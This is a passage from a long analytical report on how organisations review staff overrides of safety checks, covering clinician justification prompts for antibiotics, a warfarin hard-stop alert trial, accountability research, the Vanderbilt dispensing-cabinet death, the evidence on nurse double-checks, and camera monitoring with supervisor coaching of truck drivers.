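But doctors record the diagnosis themselves. A doctor determined to prescribe could have written "sinusitis", for which an antibiotic is sometimes appropriate, and the visit would not have been counted. The pilot results are somewhat reassuring, because relabelling alone would not have lowered the antibiotic prescribing rate for all respiratory infections combined, which fell from 38.7 to 24.2 percent. Prescribing for sinusitis and sore throat also fell, from 50.3 to 44.7 percent.

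The trial also didn't test mandatory review, because nobody was assigned to read the notes. To the extent that the prompt worked, it worked because a colleague might later open the record and see the note. The trial is therefore good evidence for deterrence, but it doesn't show whether having a reviewer read every justification would add to the effect.

### After the prompts disappeared

When the 18 months were over, the researchers switched off the interventions and followed prescribing for another year. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, an article from an infectious-disease news service, reports the results, which covered 7,489 visits. In the control practices the antibiotic rate continued to fall, from 14.2 to 11.8 percent. It rose from 6.1 to 10.2 percent in the justification practices, from 7.4 to 8.8 percent with suggested alternatives and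 from 4.8 to 6.3 percent with peer comparison. (The starting rates differ a little from those in the table, probably because the follow-up used a different statistical model.)

The gap between the justification practices and the control practices therefore shrank from about eight points to less than two and was no longer statistically significant. Only the peer comparison practices still did significantly better than the control practices.

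This rebound strengthens the case that the prompt caused the earlier improvement. If the justification practices had just had more conscientious doctors, their prescribing should have stayed low without the prompt. The rebound also suggests that most of the doctors had not formed a new habit. A hospital that wants the effect would have to keep the prompt permanently, and the trial shows only that the effect can last for 18 months.

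It is less clear why the effect of peer comparison lasted longer. The researchers suggested that clinicians notice a missing prompt sooner than a missing monthly email. They also suggested that the emails may have made careful prescribing part of how clinicians saw themselves. Debra Goff, a specialist in antibiotic use who was not involved in the study, told CIDRAP that people comply when they know someone is watching. That explains the justification results better than the peer comparison results, because the monthly emails had stopped too.

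The effect of peer comparison doesn't always last either. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* covered 260,900 visits to 29 practices that received an educational session and peer comparison feedback. Doctors prescribed antibiotics at 35.2 percent of visits before the programme and 23.0 percent during it. The rate was 28.9 percent in the 14 months after the feedback stopped, so about half of the improvement was lost. The study had no control group, so other causes may explain some of the fall and some of the later rise.

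### When the alert was almost impossible to override

A hospital could also make alerts much harder to override. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in 2006 with an alert about warfarin, a blood thinner, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists already called clinicians who ordered the two together, but some clinicians went ahead anyway.

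Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe the trial in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, most of them resident physicians, to receive either the new alert or the usual telephone call. The alert blocked the order and stated that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need". Clinicians could get round it by telephoning the pharmacy or, without speaking to anyone, by entering in the alert window that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

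The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 57 percent of the 194 alerts in the intervention group. In the control group, the software recorded when an alert would have appeared, and clinicians did not reorder in 13.5 percent of those 148 cases. Clinicians who saw the alert therefore reordered the drug about half as often. Strom and Schinnar describe them as 88 percent less likely to reorder, but that figure is the reduction in the adjusted odds.

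The university's review board stopped the trial early because the alert had disrupted treatment for four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient didn't receive it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The alerts in the intervention group concerned only 52 patients, so the disruptions affected about one in 13. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reported that none of the four came to harm. The board had originally doubted whether the trial was ethical, because it was sure that the alert would help and the control group would miss out.

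Nobody knows whether the alert did more good than harm. The researchers checked every month for delays caused by the alert, and they found four. They did not count bleeds in the two groups, so any that the alert prevented went unrecorded. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that finding out would require examining the records of the patients who received both drugs. The board may well have been right to stop the trial, but it was weighing the delays against an unmeasured benefit.

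Overriding the software was easier in the antibiotic trial than in the Philadelphia trial. A doctor with a good reason to prescribe an antibiotic for bronchitis could type a sentence and carry on, whereas one with a good reason to combine warfarin and the other antibiotic usually had to telephone a pharmacist, and some patients missed treatment they needed. The advice in the antibiotic trial was also right for nearly every patient, so following it rarely did harm. For drug alerts that doctors are usually right to override, even a mild deterrent could cause harm like that in Philadelphia.

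### Why having to explain oneself can change a decision

Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's judgments to others. In an early experiment that used a legal case, Philip Tetlock found that accountable participants remembered the evidence better and did not give extra weight to what they read first.

But accountability doesn't reliably improve thinking. Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that it makes people more self-critical only under fairly specific conditions. Before they form an opinion, people have to learn that they will be accountable. They should not know what their audience thinks, but should believe that it is well informed, cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask. The audience should also be interested in how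 they reached the decision, not only in how it turned out.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, show what happens when some of these conditions are missing. People who knew their audience's views and had not yet committed to a position mostly shifted towards those views. People who didn't know the audience's views considered the question from more sides. People who had already committed to a position put their effort into defending it.

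A doctor who sees an alert already knows the audience's view, because the alert is a warning not to go ahead. On this theory, a justification prompt should mainly produce conformity. That suited the antibiotic trial, where following the guideline was usually the right decision. It is less suitable for alerts that physicians correctly override four times out of five, because conforming would mean dropping sound orders.

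The first time a doctor sees the prompt, she has already chosen the antibiotic and may just write a defence of that choice. After a few prompts, she expects to be asked for a reason and can take that into account while she is still deciding. Likewise, staff who first learn about a retrospective review when a manager asks about last month's overrides are likely to defend what they did.

A hospital could try to hide the reviewer's opinion from doctors, for example by also reviewing some alerts they obeyed and asking the same questions. This would be hard to sustain, since people work out what their audience wants. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock gave the example of political leaders, who routinely spend a lot of time with pollsters to learn what the public thinks. Doctors would probably learn the reviewer's opinion after only a few conversations.

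Doctors may also feel answerable to a different audience from the one the organisation has in mind. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff at several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the group they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. A resident whose override goes to the pharmacy may be thinking mainly of what the senior physician on the ward would say.

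### Accountability and trusting the software too much

Most of this research concerns human opinions, but one group of researchers studied automation bias in people who work with automated advice. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other information.

Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes the kind of task they used. Eighty students "flew" a simple simulated aircraft, which meant tracking a target with a joystick while watching a map and several gauges. For half of them, an automated aid announced events and recommended what to do. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges never were. On six occasions the aid failed to announce an event, and students who had the aid missed 2.44 of these events on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the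 gauges or the map contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. (The aid was still useful overall, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the others.)

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that accountability reduced such errors when participants had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions or for their overall performance. A later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had a similar result. In a simulated combat task, 52 students had to identify enemies using an aid that was right 60 or 80 percent of the time. Those with the worse aid made more mistakes, but the difference disappeared when students were held accountable.

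The results were weaker for professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable made fewer errors, but the researchers found this link only afterwards, and it may just mean that careful pilots tend both to feel responsible and to check their instruments. Pilots may also already feel so accountable that an experimenter's instructions add little, which could be true of doctors as well.

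In these laboratory experiments, accountability for accuracy made people better at disregarding wrong advice. But a hospital that asks for reasons only after an override holds doctors accountable only for disobeying the software, which could increase over-reliance on it. Also asking for reasons in some of the cases where the doctor obeyed would be more even-handed, though doctors would have to type more.

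Reviewing how doctors decided helps avoid blaming them for bad luck, because a sound override can still precede a bad outcome. But *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment* (2011) found that holding people accountable for how they decided improved judgments, compared with accountability for outcomes, only in relatively simple tasks, where the right answer is a sum of separate factors. It gave no advantage in tasks where the factors interact and people do better by comparing the case with others they remember. Checking a dose against a patient's weight is closer to the first sort of task, and deciding on a risky combination for a patient with several illnesses is closer to the second.

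*Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* is even more discouraging. Participants had to justify their judgments in randomly selected trials, much as a hospital might review a random sample of overrides. Having to justify judgments didn't change how accurate they were or how participants made them. It only made participants less confident in those they had to justify.

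### Do people learn to type anything?

People in a hurry may well stop thinking about what they type if a text field accepts anything, as happened with the gibberish in the Riyadh log and the false explanations in Leuven. Requiring a response also doesn't guarantee a better decision. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, compared two alerts about combining warfarin with common painkillers, an ordinary passive alert and one that clinicians had to answer. Clinicians did not reorder the drug after 25 percent of the alerts that required an answer and 28 percent of the passive ones, so the requirement made no detectable difference.

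Even the nearly hard stop became less effective with time. Its success rate was highest in the first three months and then declined steadily, but it was still higher than the control group's when the trial ended.

The antibiotic trial is the main evidence on the other side. Clinicians in the justification practices prescribed less, even though they could have typed a single letter and prescribed as before. In the hard-stop trial, clinicians could have got past any alert by entering the pneumonia reason, whether or not it was true. They did so for only seven of 194 alerts. Some of the others phoned the pharmacist instead, but evidently few were willing to enter a specific medical reason that might be false.

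One likely explanation for the difference is how often people see the prompt. Clinicians in the antibiotic trial each saw, on average, about four patients a month with the relevant illnesses. Even at the original prescribing rate, they would have had to justify an antibiotic for these illnesses only about once a month. Physicians in Riyadh saw far more alerts, too many to write a thoughtful explanation for each one.

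The explanation was also easier for others to see in the antibiotic trial, because it went into the patient's record, where colleagues would come across it, rather than into a log that few people open. If a clinician left the field empty, the record would say that no justification was given. Organisations don't always accept this feature. When researchers adapted the prompt for opioid painkillers in *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians*, the committees that govern the software asked them not to state directly that a justification was missing, which made it easier for doctors to avoid giving one.

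*Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, a 2026 trial protocol, describes another current project, which uses a statistical model to identify patients at elevated risk of an opioid overdose. The software asks doctors to justify risky orders, such as a high dose or an opioid together with a benzodiazepine sedative, only for those patients. This should reduce doctors' typing, but the prompt won't protect patients whom the model wrongly classes as low-risk.

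Requiring a written justification can deter doctors from overriding an alert even if most of the entries they do write are useless. A doctor who would be embarrassed to write "patient insisted" may decide against the antibiotic, and then writes no entry. But a hospital that wants to use the entries to repair its alerts needs them to be informative. The antibiotic trial measured prescriptions, so it gives no reason to think the justifications were true.

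## Hospital medicine cabinets: override reports and second signatures

Nurses override safety checks too, often at the locked cabinet that holds a ward's drugs. An override there skips a pharmacist's check, and a mistake can reach the patient within minutes.

### How the cabinet and its override report work

An automated dispensing cabinet is a set of computer-controlled locked drawers. Most hospitals distribute drugs mainly through these cabinets, according to *Guidelines for the Safe Use of Automated Dispensing Cabinets* from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit that studies medication errors. Normally, a physician enters an order and a pharmacist checks it. The drug then appears under the patient's name on the cabinet's screen, and the nurse selects it to open the drawer.

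An override lets a nurse open a cabinet drawer before a pharmacist has checked an order. Hospitals allow this because a patient who has stopped breathing can't wait for the pharmacist. Unlike a physician who overrides a drug alert, the nurse may not be dismissing a specific warning, because nobody has checked for dangers yet. But the cabinet may also show a soft alert, for example that the drug is not on the patient's list.

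The cabinet records who removed which drug, for which patient and when. A hospital can use these records to produce an override report, which lists every removal that bypassed the pharmacist. The reviewer, usually a pharmacist or a nurse manager, tries to match each removal with an order. If a matching order arrived a few minutes later, the nurse probably couldn't wait. If there is no order, the reviewer has to find out why. A physician may have given a spoken order during an emergency and nobody wrote it down, the nurse may have expected an order that never came, or the nurse may have taken the wrong drug.

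Said, Joosub and colleagues point out in *Analyzing override patterns in profiled automated dispensing cabinets at a tertiary care hospital in Saudi Arabia* that nurses have to judge complex orders alone when no pharmacist reviews them. They also note that no national standard defines an acceptable override rate. A manager who sees that nurses took 5 percent of drugs by override therefore has no benchmark for that figure. The same rate would also mean different things in an emergency department and on a rehabilitation ward.

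### The death at Vanderbilt

The best-documented cabinet override took place at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville on 26 December 2017. The details come mainly from CMS's *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), which combines the findings of a federal inspection with the hospital's reply. (CMS, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, runs the main public health insurance programmes in the United States.)

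A 75-year-old woman recovering from a brain bleed was due for a scan and asked for something to calm her because she was claustrophobic. At 2:47 p.m. a physician's order for the sedative Versed reached the system, and a pharmacist approved it two minutes later. RaDonda Vaught, the nurse who went to fetch it, searched for "VE" under the patient's name and found nothing, because the cabinet listed drugs by their generic names and Versed's is midazolam. She switched to override, typed "VE" again and took the first drug on the list, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.

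She took the vial from the cabinet at 2:59, walked to the scanning area, injected the drug and left. At 3:29 staff called for emergency help because the patient was unresponsive and had no pulse. They restarted her heart, but she had severe brain damage and died early the next morning.

The nurse had missed several warnings. One message on the cabinet's screen said the drug was not on the patient's list, and another, in a red box, said overrides were for urgent orders. The vial's cap read "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT". Vecuronium, unlike Versed, comes as a powder that has to be mixed with liquid. The nurse told inspectors she had been talking to a trainee while she searched. She had read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial without checking the name again.

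Reading an override report the next morning could not have saved this patient. A pharmacist alerted when the drawer opened would have had only a few minutes to intervene before the nurse reached the scanning area. Software could have flagged the removal, though, because the nurse took a paralysing drug that nobody had ordered for the patient and left an approved sedative in the cabinet. Such alerts would sometimes be false alarms, because in real emergencies staff often enter the order after taking the drug.

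Another nurse recognised the mistake within about 15 minutes of receiving the bag with the used vial. The patient had already collapsed, which gave the nurse a reason to look closely, but the discovery still suggests that a second person who read the label before the injection could have prevented the death.

### Were overrides routine?

Vaught told the Tennessee nursing board in 2021 that nurses at Vanderbilt used overrides every day, even to get a bag of fluids. According to Kaiser Health News, she said the hospital had told nurses to use overrides to get around delays while it replaced its electronic records system. She also said this patient's care alone had involved at least 20 overrides in three days.

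The hospital's medication safety officer, however, testified at Vaught's trial that the cabinets had technical problems in 2017 but that the hospital had fixed them weeks before the death. During the inspection, the hospital's regulatory officer stressed how many safety checks the nurse had passed through.

The timeline supports the hospital on one narrow point, because the pharmacist had approved the Versed ten minutes before the override, so the override wasn't needed to avoid a delay. But both accounts could be largely true. Nurses who had needed overrides for weeks might well have kept using them out of habit after the cabinets were working again, much as physicians keep dismissing drug alerts that are usually false.

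The inspection didn't settle the question. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, points out in *Avoiding the blame game in preventing medical errors* that the inspectors did not discuss how many overrides nurses made each day. If nurses routinely used overrides to keep up with their work, this one would look less like a reckless exception.

If every patient needed 20 overrides in three days, the reports for a 20-patient ward would list about 4,000 a month. Vaught's figure may be too high for a typical patient, but even 1,000 a month would be too many for reviewers to investigate one by one, and an unjustified removal would be hard to spot among them.

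### What inspectors found, and who paid for the error

Inspectors came to Vanderbilt in late October 2018, ten months after the death, in response to a complaint. They concluded that the hospital's failings put all its patients in "immediate jeopardy". The hospital's policy already required a pharmacist to review an order before a nurse removed the drug, unless the delay would harm the patient. But its policies did not specify how or how often staff should monitor patients after giving them high-risk drugs.

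The inspectors also criticised how the hospital had responded to the death. A group of managers and clinicians had met in January 2018, and by March the hospital had taken vecuronium off the list of drugs that nurses could remove by override. It left rocuronium, a similar paralysing drug, on the list. When inspectors asked for a demonstration, a pharmacist typed "RO" and the drawer opened. The hospital said that patients who need a breathing tube urgently could suffer if staff had to wait for the drug. That is a reasonable argument for access, but it doesn't explain why the hospital had added no other safeguard.

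Training for nurses began more than two months after the death. The inspectors found no evidence that the senior medical committees had discussed the error, and the hospital had not reported it to the state. The medical examiner's office heard only of a possible medication error, without the drug's name, and declined to investigate.

The cabinet had recorded the override, and Vaught told the patient's doctors what she had done as soon as her colleague showed her the vial, so the hospital didn't need a better log to discover this error. It lacked a reliable way to make changes across all its wards in response to one known override.

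CMS threatened to end the hospital's Medicare agreement, a major source of income, effective 9 December 2018, according to *CMS threatens to terminate Vanderbilt’s Medicare contract after fatal medication error* (Becker’s Hospital Review). The agency accepted the hospital's corrective action plan on 29 November, according to *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan* (Nashville Medical News, 2018).

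Vaught lost her job within days and later her nursing licence. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and acquitted her of the more serious charge of reckless homicide. A judge sentenced her to three years' probation. Prosecutors charged only Vaught, although the lead investigator testified that the hospital bore a heavy share of the responsibility, according to Kaiser Health News.

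The American Nurses Association warned that the verdict would discourage staff from reporting their mistakes. Nobody has shown how large that effect is, but it matters for override review because a reviewer often can't tell from the report alone whether a nurse took out the wrong drug or was responding to an undocumented emergency. The reviewer needs the nurse's honest explanation, and a nurse who fears prosecution may not give one.

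### Would the new safeguards have prevented the death?

The hospital's plan of November 2018 combined override review with changes to the cabinet, the packaging and the bedside routine. These measures differ greatly in how likely they would have been to prevent the original error:

| Measure | Would it have stopped the 2017 error? |
|---|---|
| Removing vecuronium from the override list | Very probably, since nobody had ordered it |
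| Making staff search for "PARA" to find paralysing drugs | Very probably, since "VE" would no longer find one |
| Shrink-wrapping the vials and adding a stronger warning on the screen | Possibly, though the nurse had missed earlier warnings |
| Having two nurses check a paralysing drug before giving it | Doubtful, since the nurse thought she had a sedative |
| Reviewing a monthly override report | No, since the patient died the next day |

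The monthly report covered only paralysing drugs, which kept it short enough to read. The medication safety officer was to compile it with senior nurses, pharmacists and physicians. A committee and the wards would then judge whether each override had been appropriate. The plan called for these reports for three months and "periodically" after that. Three months is a short trial for such a rare error, because even a badly designed system would probably go that long without another death.

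If the report had shown nurses repeatedly taking paralysing drugs for patients who were not on ventilators, the committee could still have changed the cabinet before anyone else was harmed.

A nurse who believes she is holding Versed has no reason to call a colleague for the two-nurse check on paralysing drugs. The plan required the check where the electronic system prompted for it, but a bedside system can prompt only after it identifies the drug, usually from the nurse's scan of the vial. The hospital had not yet introduced scanning in the radiology department when the inspectors visited. The cabinet, however, registered which drawer it opened. A hospital could set the cabinet to require a second person to log in before a paralysing drug comes out by override.

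The hospital also promised monthly reports on the two-nurse check until staff reached 100 percent compliance. But the reports can only show whether both nurses signed, and the second nurse can sign without reading the label.

### What hospitals are expected to do now

ISMP's best practices for hospitals have covered cabinet overrides since 2020. The American Pharmacists Association's *ISMP releases updated medication safety best practices for hospitals* explains that hospitals should limit the variety of drugs that staff can remove by override, require an order before anyone removes a drug, and monitor whether overrides are appropriate. The nurse still needs a prescriber's order, which can be spoken, so an override should skip only the pharmacist's review. ISMP has also recommended that a second person witness or check some high-risk removals.

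MedPro Group's *Reducing Risks Associated With Automated Dispensing Cabinets*, a checklist from a malpractice insurer, asks whether the hospital restricts overrides to cases where waiting for the pharmacist could harm the patient. It also asks whether a group from several professions decides which drugs are available by override and who may take them. For emergency departments, *Medication overrides pose much higher level of risk* recommends that prescribers, nurses and pharmacists regularly meet to review the override list and the drugs that staff override most often. Pharmacists reviewing overrides alone may not know how urgently a drug was needed.

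The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, requires less. In 2018 it began requiring hospitals that use cabinets to have a policy on which overrides they review and how often, but it said they did not have to review all of them. A hospital could meet that requirement by reviewing a small sample each quarter, which would miss most individual errors. The Joint Commission shortened its hospital standards considerably in 2026, so the current wording may differ.

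ISMP's more recent advice deals mostly with the cabinet's search function. Since 2019 it has recommended that staff type at least the first five letters of a drug's name. This would have separated Versed from vecuronium, which share only their first two letters. But a nurse who typed "VERSE" into a cabinet that listed only generic names would have found nothing, and might still have used the override.

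In ECRI's *ISMP Issues Call to Action to Prevent Errors with Automated Dispensing Cabinets*, ISMP's president calls the five-letter rule a valuable interim measure and asks for better search technology. Becker's Hospital Review's *ISMP urges enhanced safety measures for dispensing cabinets* lists some of ISMP's other recommendations, including that staff select the reason for using a high-risk drug before the cabinet releases it. A nurse choosing between "breathing tube" and "anxiety" might notice that she has selected the wrong drug. Like the prompt in the antibiotic trial, the question could work even if nobody reads the answers, provided staff don't see it too often.

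### Has anyone tested the review of cabinet and pump overrides?

A brief search found no before-and-after study of pharmacist review of cabinet overrides that counted wrong-drug errors or injuries. The professional standards therefore rest mainly on reasoning from accidents and on the plausible assumption that an extra pharmacist check catches some mistakes.

As with drug alerts, a fall in the override rate alone would not fill this gap. A hospital could learn more by counting overrides that have no matching order, which would help it find unjustified removals, and by recording how long patients waited for urgent drugs, which would show whether the review was causing delays.

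Counting the errors themselves is difficult because hospitals record so few. *Reducing Medication Errors by Adopting Automatic Dispensing Cabinets in Critical Care Units* compared periods of about six months before and after intensive care wards with 116 beds introduced cabinets. Staff reported eight dispensing errors in the first period and none in the second. Errors in giving the drugs rose from 17 to 22, an increase that chance could easily explain. The study tested the cabinets, not the review of overrides, but a test of review would face the same difficulty. If review cut errors from 17 to eight or nine in wards of this size, the difference could still be due to chance. A convincing study would need many hospitals, or observers to find unreported errors.

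Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate, produce similar logs. A "smart" pump has a library of drugs with dose limits. If the nurse programs a dose outside a soft limit, the pump shows an alert that the nurse can override. The pump stores the event, and many hospitals use these records to adjust limits that trigger too many false alerts.

The best-known controlled study of infusion pump alerts took place in heart surgery units at Brigham and Women's Hospital. Rothschild and colleagues (2005) switched the alerts on and off in alternating periods and found no significant difference in serious medication errors. Nurses bypassed the drug library, which holds the pump's limits, for about a quarter of the infusions. The study tested the alerts, not the review of override logs, but it points to a limit of such reviews. An infusion that bypasses the library triggers no alert,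 so it never appears in the override log. A low number of overrides is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often staff bypass the library.

### Does a second signature catch mistakes?

Many hospitals require two nurses to check selected high-risk drugs before giving them, whether or not the drug came from the cabinet by override. Unlike a monthly report, the second signature comes early enough to protect the patient.

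How the nurses carry out the check matters a great deal. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the order and the label and works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a "primed" check, the first nurse says something like "this is two milligrams of Versed" and asks for agreement. A colleague would probably have agreed if Vaught had held out a syringe and called it Versed, but would probably have stopped her after reading the vial's label. The review *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* notes that checks in practice range between these two types, so a record that a check was completed is not evidence that it was independent.

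Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies of double-checking in hospitals. Of the three they rated as good quality, one found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and the third reported only how often staff followed the policy. None of the 13 studies examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients. The reviewers found insufficient evidence that two people make fewer errors than one.

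Some later writers have overstated this conclusion. For example, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses to Reduce Medication Administration Errors* cites the review as showing that double-checking is not effective. Most of the studies did not establish whether the checks were independent, so they can't show that independent checks don't work.

Westbrook and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem by having observers record how 298 nurses gave 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. Someone who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses made a complete check for more than 93 percent of these, but only 36 of the checks were independent.

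Where the policy required a double-check, the researchers found no significant difference in errors between doses that received one and doses that did not (odds ratio 0.89, 95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). This result applies only to primed checks, because nearly all the checks were primed and the 36 independent ones are far too few to judge that method. The interval is consistent with a modest benefit, but it makes it unlikely that the primed checks were preventing most errors, as many people would expect a second signature to do.

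The results were better when nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it, with the odds of an error about 29 percent lower. Nurses may pay more attention to a check they have decided they need. But nurses who volunteer for an extra check may also be more careful in general, in which case the check itself would explain less of the difference. On the other hand, nurses may ask for help mainly with difficult doses, which would make the true benefit larger than the measured one.

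Simulations give some idea of how double-checks fail. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could have caught at the double-check but that reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and did not notice the mistake. In the other 15, they presumably never checked that step. Some serious errors also happened too late for the check to catch. Mistakes in calculating or programming an infusion rate made up 23 percent of all clinically severe errors, and a signature on a correctly prepared drug does not prevent them. Resuscitation is an especially hard test, but it is also the kind of emergency for which hospitals allow overrides.

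Staff may also skip most of the check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioid painkillers, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in the double-check. Nearly half checked the dose, but fewer than 30 percent completed any other item. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists common obstacles on real wards, such as interruptions, heavy workloads and no available second nurse. Some nurses also see little risk in the drug or little need for the check.

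A second signature can make each nurse less careful, because both may assume that the other will catch a mistake. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* mentions this diffusion of responsibility as one objection to double-checking. It also describes an older comparison in which nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 drugs with a double-check and 2.98 with a single check. The original researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically.

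At that rate, nurses would have to double-check about 1,160 doses to prevent one error. Westbrook and colleagues found that each check took 6.4 minutes on average, so preventing one error would take about 124 hours. This estimate is rough because it combines data from two very different hospitals, and the older study may have missed many errors. It still suggests that a hospital should think carefully before requiring a second signature for every drug, although preventing one error with a paralysing drug could justify far more than 124 hours of checking.

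*Medical error in neonatal units*, an Italian survey of 89 newborn units, does not clearly support double-checking every drug. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units that double-checked all drugs (95 percent confidence interval 2.11 to 18.6). But units with no double-check did not report significantly more errors than those that checked everything, although they should have done worst if double-checking explained the difference. Units that check only high-risk drugs may be busier, treat sicker babies or report their errors more honestly.

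ISMP ranks checklists and double-checks fourth of seven ways to prevent errors, and recommends using double-checks selectively and in a standard way. For paralysing drugs, a hospital could have the cabinet prompt for a witness, and have the second nurse read the drug's name from the vial before hearing what the first nurse thinks it is. This should catch a mix-up like the one at Vanderbilt, although nobody has tested it in a trial. It would also take time in an emergency, so a fair test would have to count delayed treatment as well as wrong drugs.

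## Truck drivers: warning lights alone against warnings followed by a supervisor's review

*Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment by researchers at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US government research agency. The comparison was roughly between commercial drivers who only received a warning and drivers who received the same warning and then had to go over the record with someone. None of the hospital studies made that comparison among staff. The experiment ran from April 2012 to July 2014 with 315 vehicles and 625 drivers from two companies. One company delivered goods to convenience stores in refrigerated trucks, and the other sent technicians in pickup trucks to maintain oil and gas sites.

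### What the equipment recorded

Each vehicle had one camera facing the road and another facing the driver. A sensor detected hard braking, swerving and other sudden movements. When a movement exceeded a set threshold, the unit saved 30 seconds of video, half of it from before the trigger. A small light near the rear-view mirror stayed green during smooth driving and flashed yellow or red after a harsh manoeuvre.

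The light came on in response to something the driver had already done. Unlike a physician who overrides a drug alert, a driver who brakes hard may never have ignored a warning, so the video record closely resembles an override log but is not the same.

Some fleets use systems that produce a true override log, because they report a violation to the manager only if the driver hasn't complied within 15 seconds of a spoken warning to slow down or buckle up. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking safety in the United States, evaluated a camera-free monitoring system in *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's Advanced System Testing Utilizing a Data Acquisition* (2016). But the evaluation aimed to test the system as a whole, not what a manager's review adds to the spoken warning.

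In the NIOSH experiment, trained observers working for the company that supplied the system checked each clip for about 60 risky behaviours and scored it from 0 to 4. A clip could score 3 or 4 for one serious act, such as texting, or for several lesser ones together, such as moderate speeding without a seat belt.

The main outcome was the share of sampled clips that scored 3 or 4, rather than the number of clips, because a driver can learn to brake gently and still use a phone. The vendor normally adjusts the trigger as drivers adapt, so that clips keep coming in, and supervisors used those clips for coaching. To measure the results, the researchers had the vendor set a second, more sensitive trigger and leave it unchanged for the whole study. The observers scored one randomly chosen clip per vehicle per day from this second trigger, so the supervisors' choice of clips to discuss did not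 affect which clips the researchers counted.

### What a coaching session was

The vendor's website flagged clips with a score of 3 or 4. Each week, supervisors were supposed to meet privately with every driver who had a flagged clip and watch it together. They were told to name the risky behaviour, go over company policy and praise safe driving, like a sports coach reviewing a recorded match. They then logged the session.

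In the first of four periods, the cameras recorded but no drivers got lights or coaching. Group 1 then had lights alone in the second period and lights with coaching in the third. Group 2 had these in the opposite order, and the control group had neither. In the fourth period, all three groups again had no lights or coaching. Throughout the study, every site displayed a weekly graph of how safely its drivers drove as a group, so even the control drivers received some feedback.

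The researchers randomly assigned the 13 oil and gas sites to the three groups, but assigned the seven delivery sites by other methods.

### What the lights and the coaching achieved

In Groups 1 and 2, the share of clips showing serious risky driving fell from 10.5 percent at the start to 6.0 percent during coaching. In the control group it fell from 12.6 to 9.8 percent over the same periods, so some of the improvement would probably have happened without coaching.

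Bell and colleagues report their results as adjusted odds ratios, which compare how much the odds of a serious clip changed in two groups. A ratio of 1 means that both groups changed equally, and a ratio below 1 means that the first group improved more. The last column is a simpler calculation from the published numbers of clips:

| Comparison | Published odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Ratio calculated from the clip counts |
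|---|---|---|
| Lights only, against control | 0.86 (0.51 to 1.43) | 0.92 |
| Coaching and lights, against control | 0.52 (0.33 to 0.82) | 0.72 |
| Coaching and lights, against lights only | 0.61 (0.43 to 0.86) | 0.78 |
| After the programme ended, against control | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.60) | 0.51 |

(The first and third calculated ratios are approximate, because the paper doesn't give a separate starting figure for Group 1.)

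If the published ratios are taken at face value, coaching combined with warning lights cut the odds of serious risky driving by 48 percent compared with the control group, and by 39 percent compared with lights alone. Lights alone made no statistically detectable difference.

The clip counts suggest a smaller benefit from coaching than a ratio of 0.52 implies. If the coached drivers had changed only as much as the control drivers, about 8.2 percent of their clips would have been serious. Observers found 6.0 percent, whereas a ratio of 0.52 would have meant about 4.4 percent. Statistical adjustment can change such figures, but the last three published ratios are all very close to the squares of the simple ones. The calculation may have added the changes in the two coached groups instead of averaging them, which would produce this pattern. This explanation is a guess, and the seat belt results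 fit it less well. If it is right, the effect of coaching is still statistically significant, but smaller.

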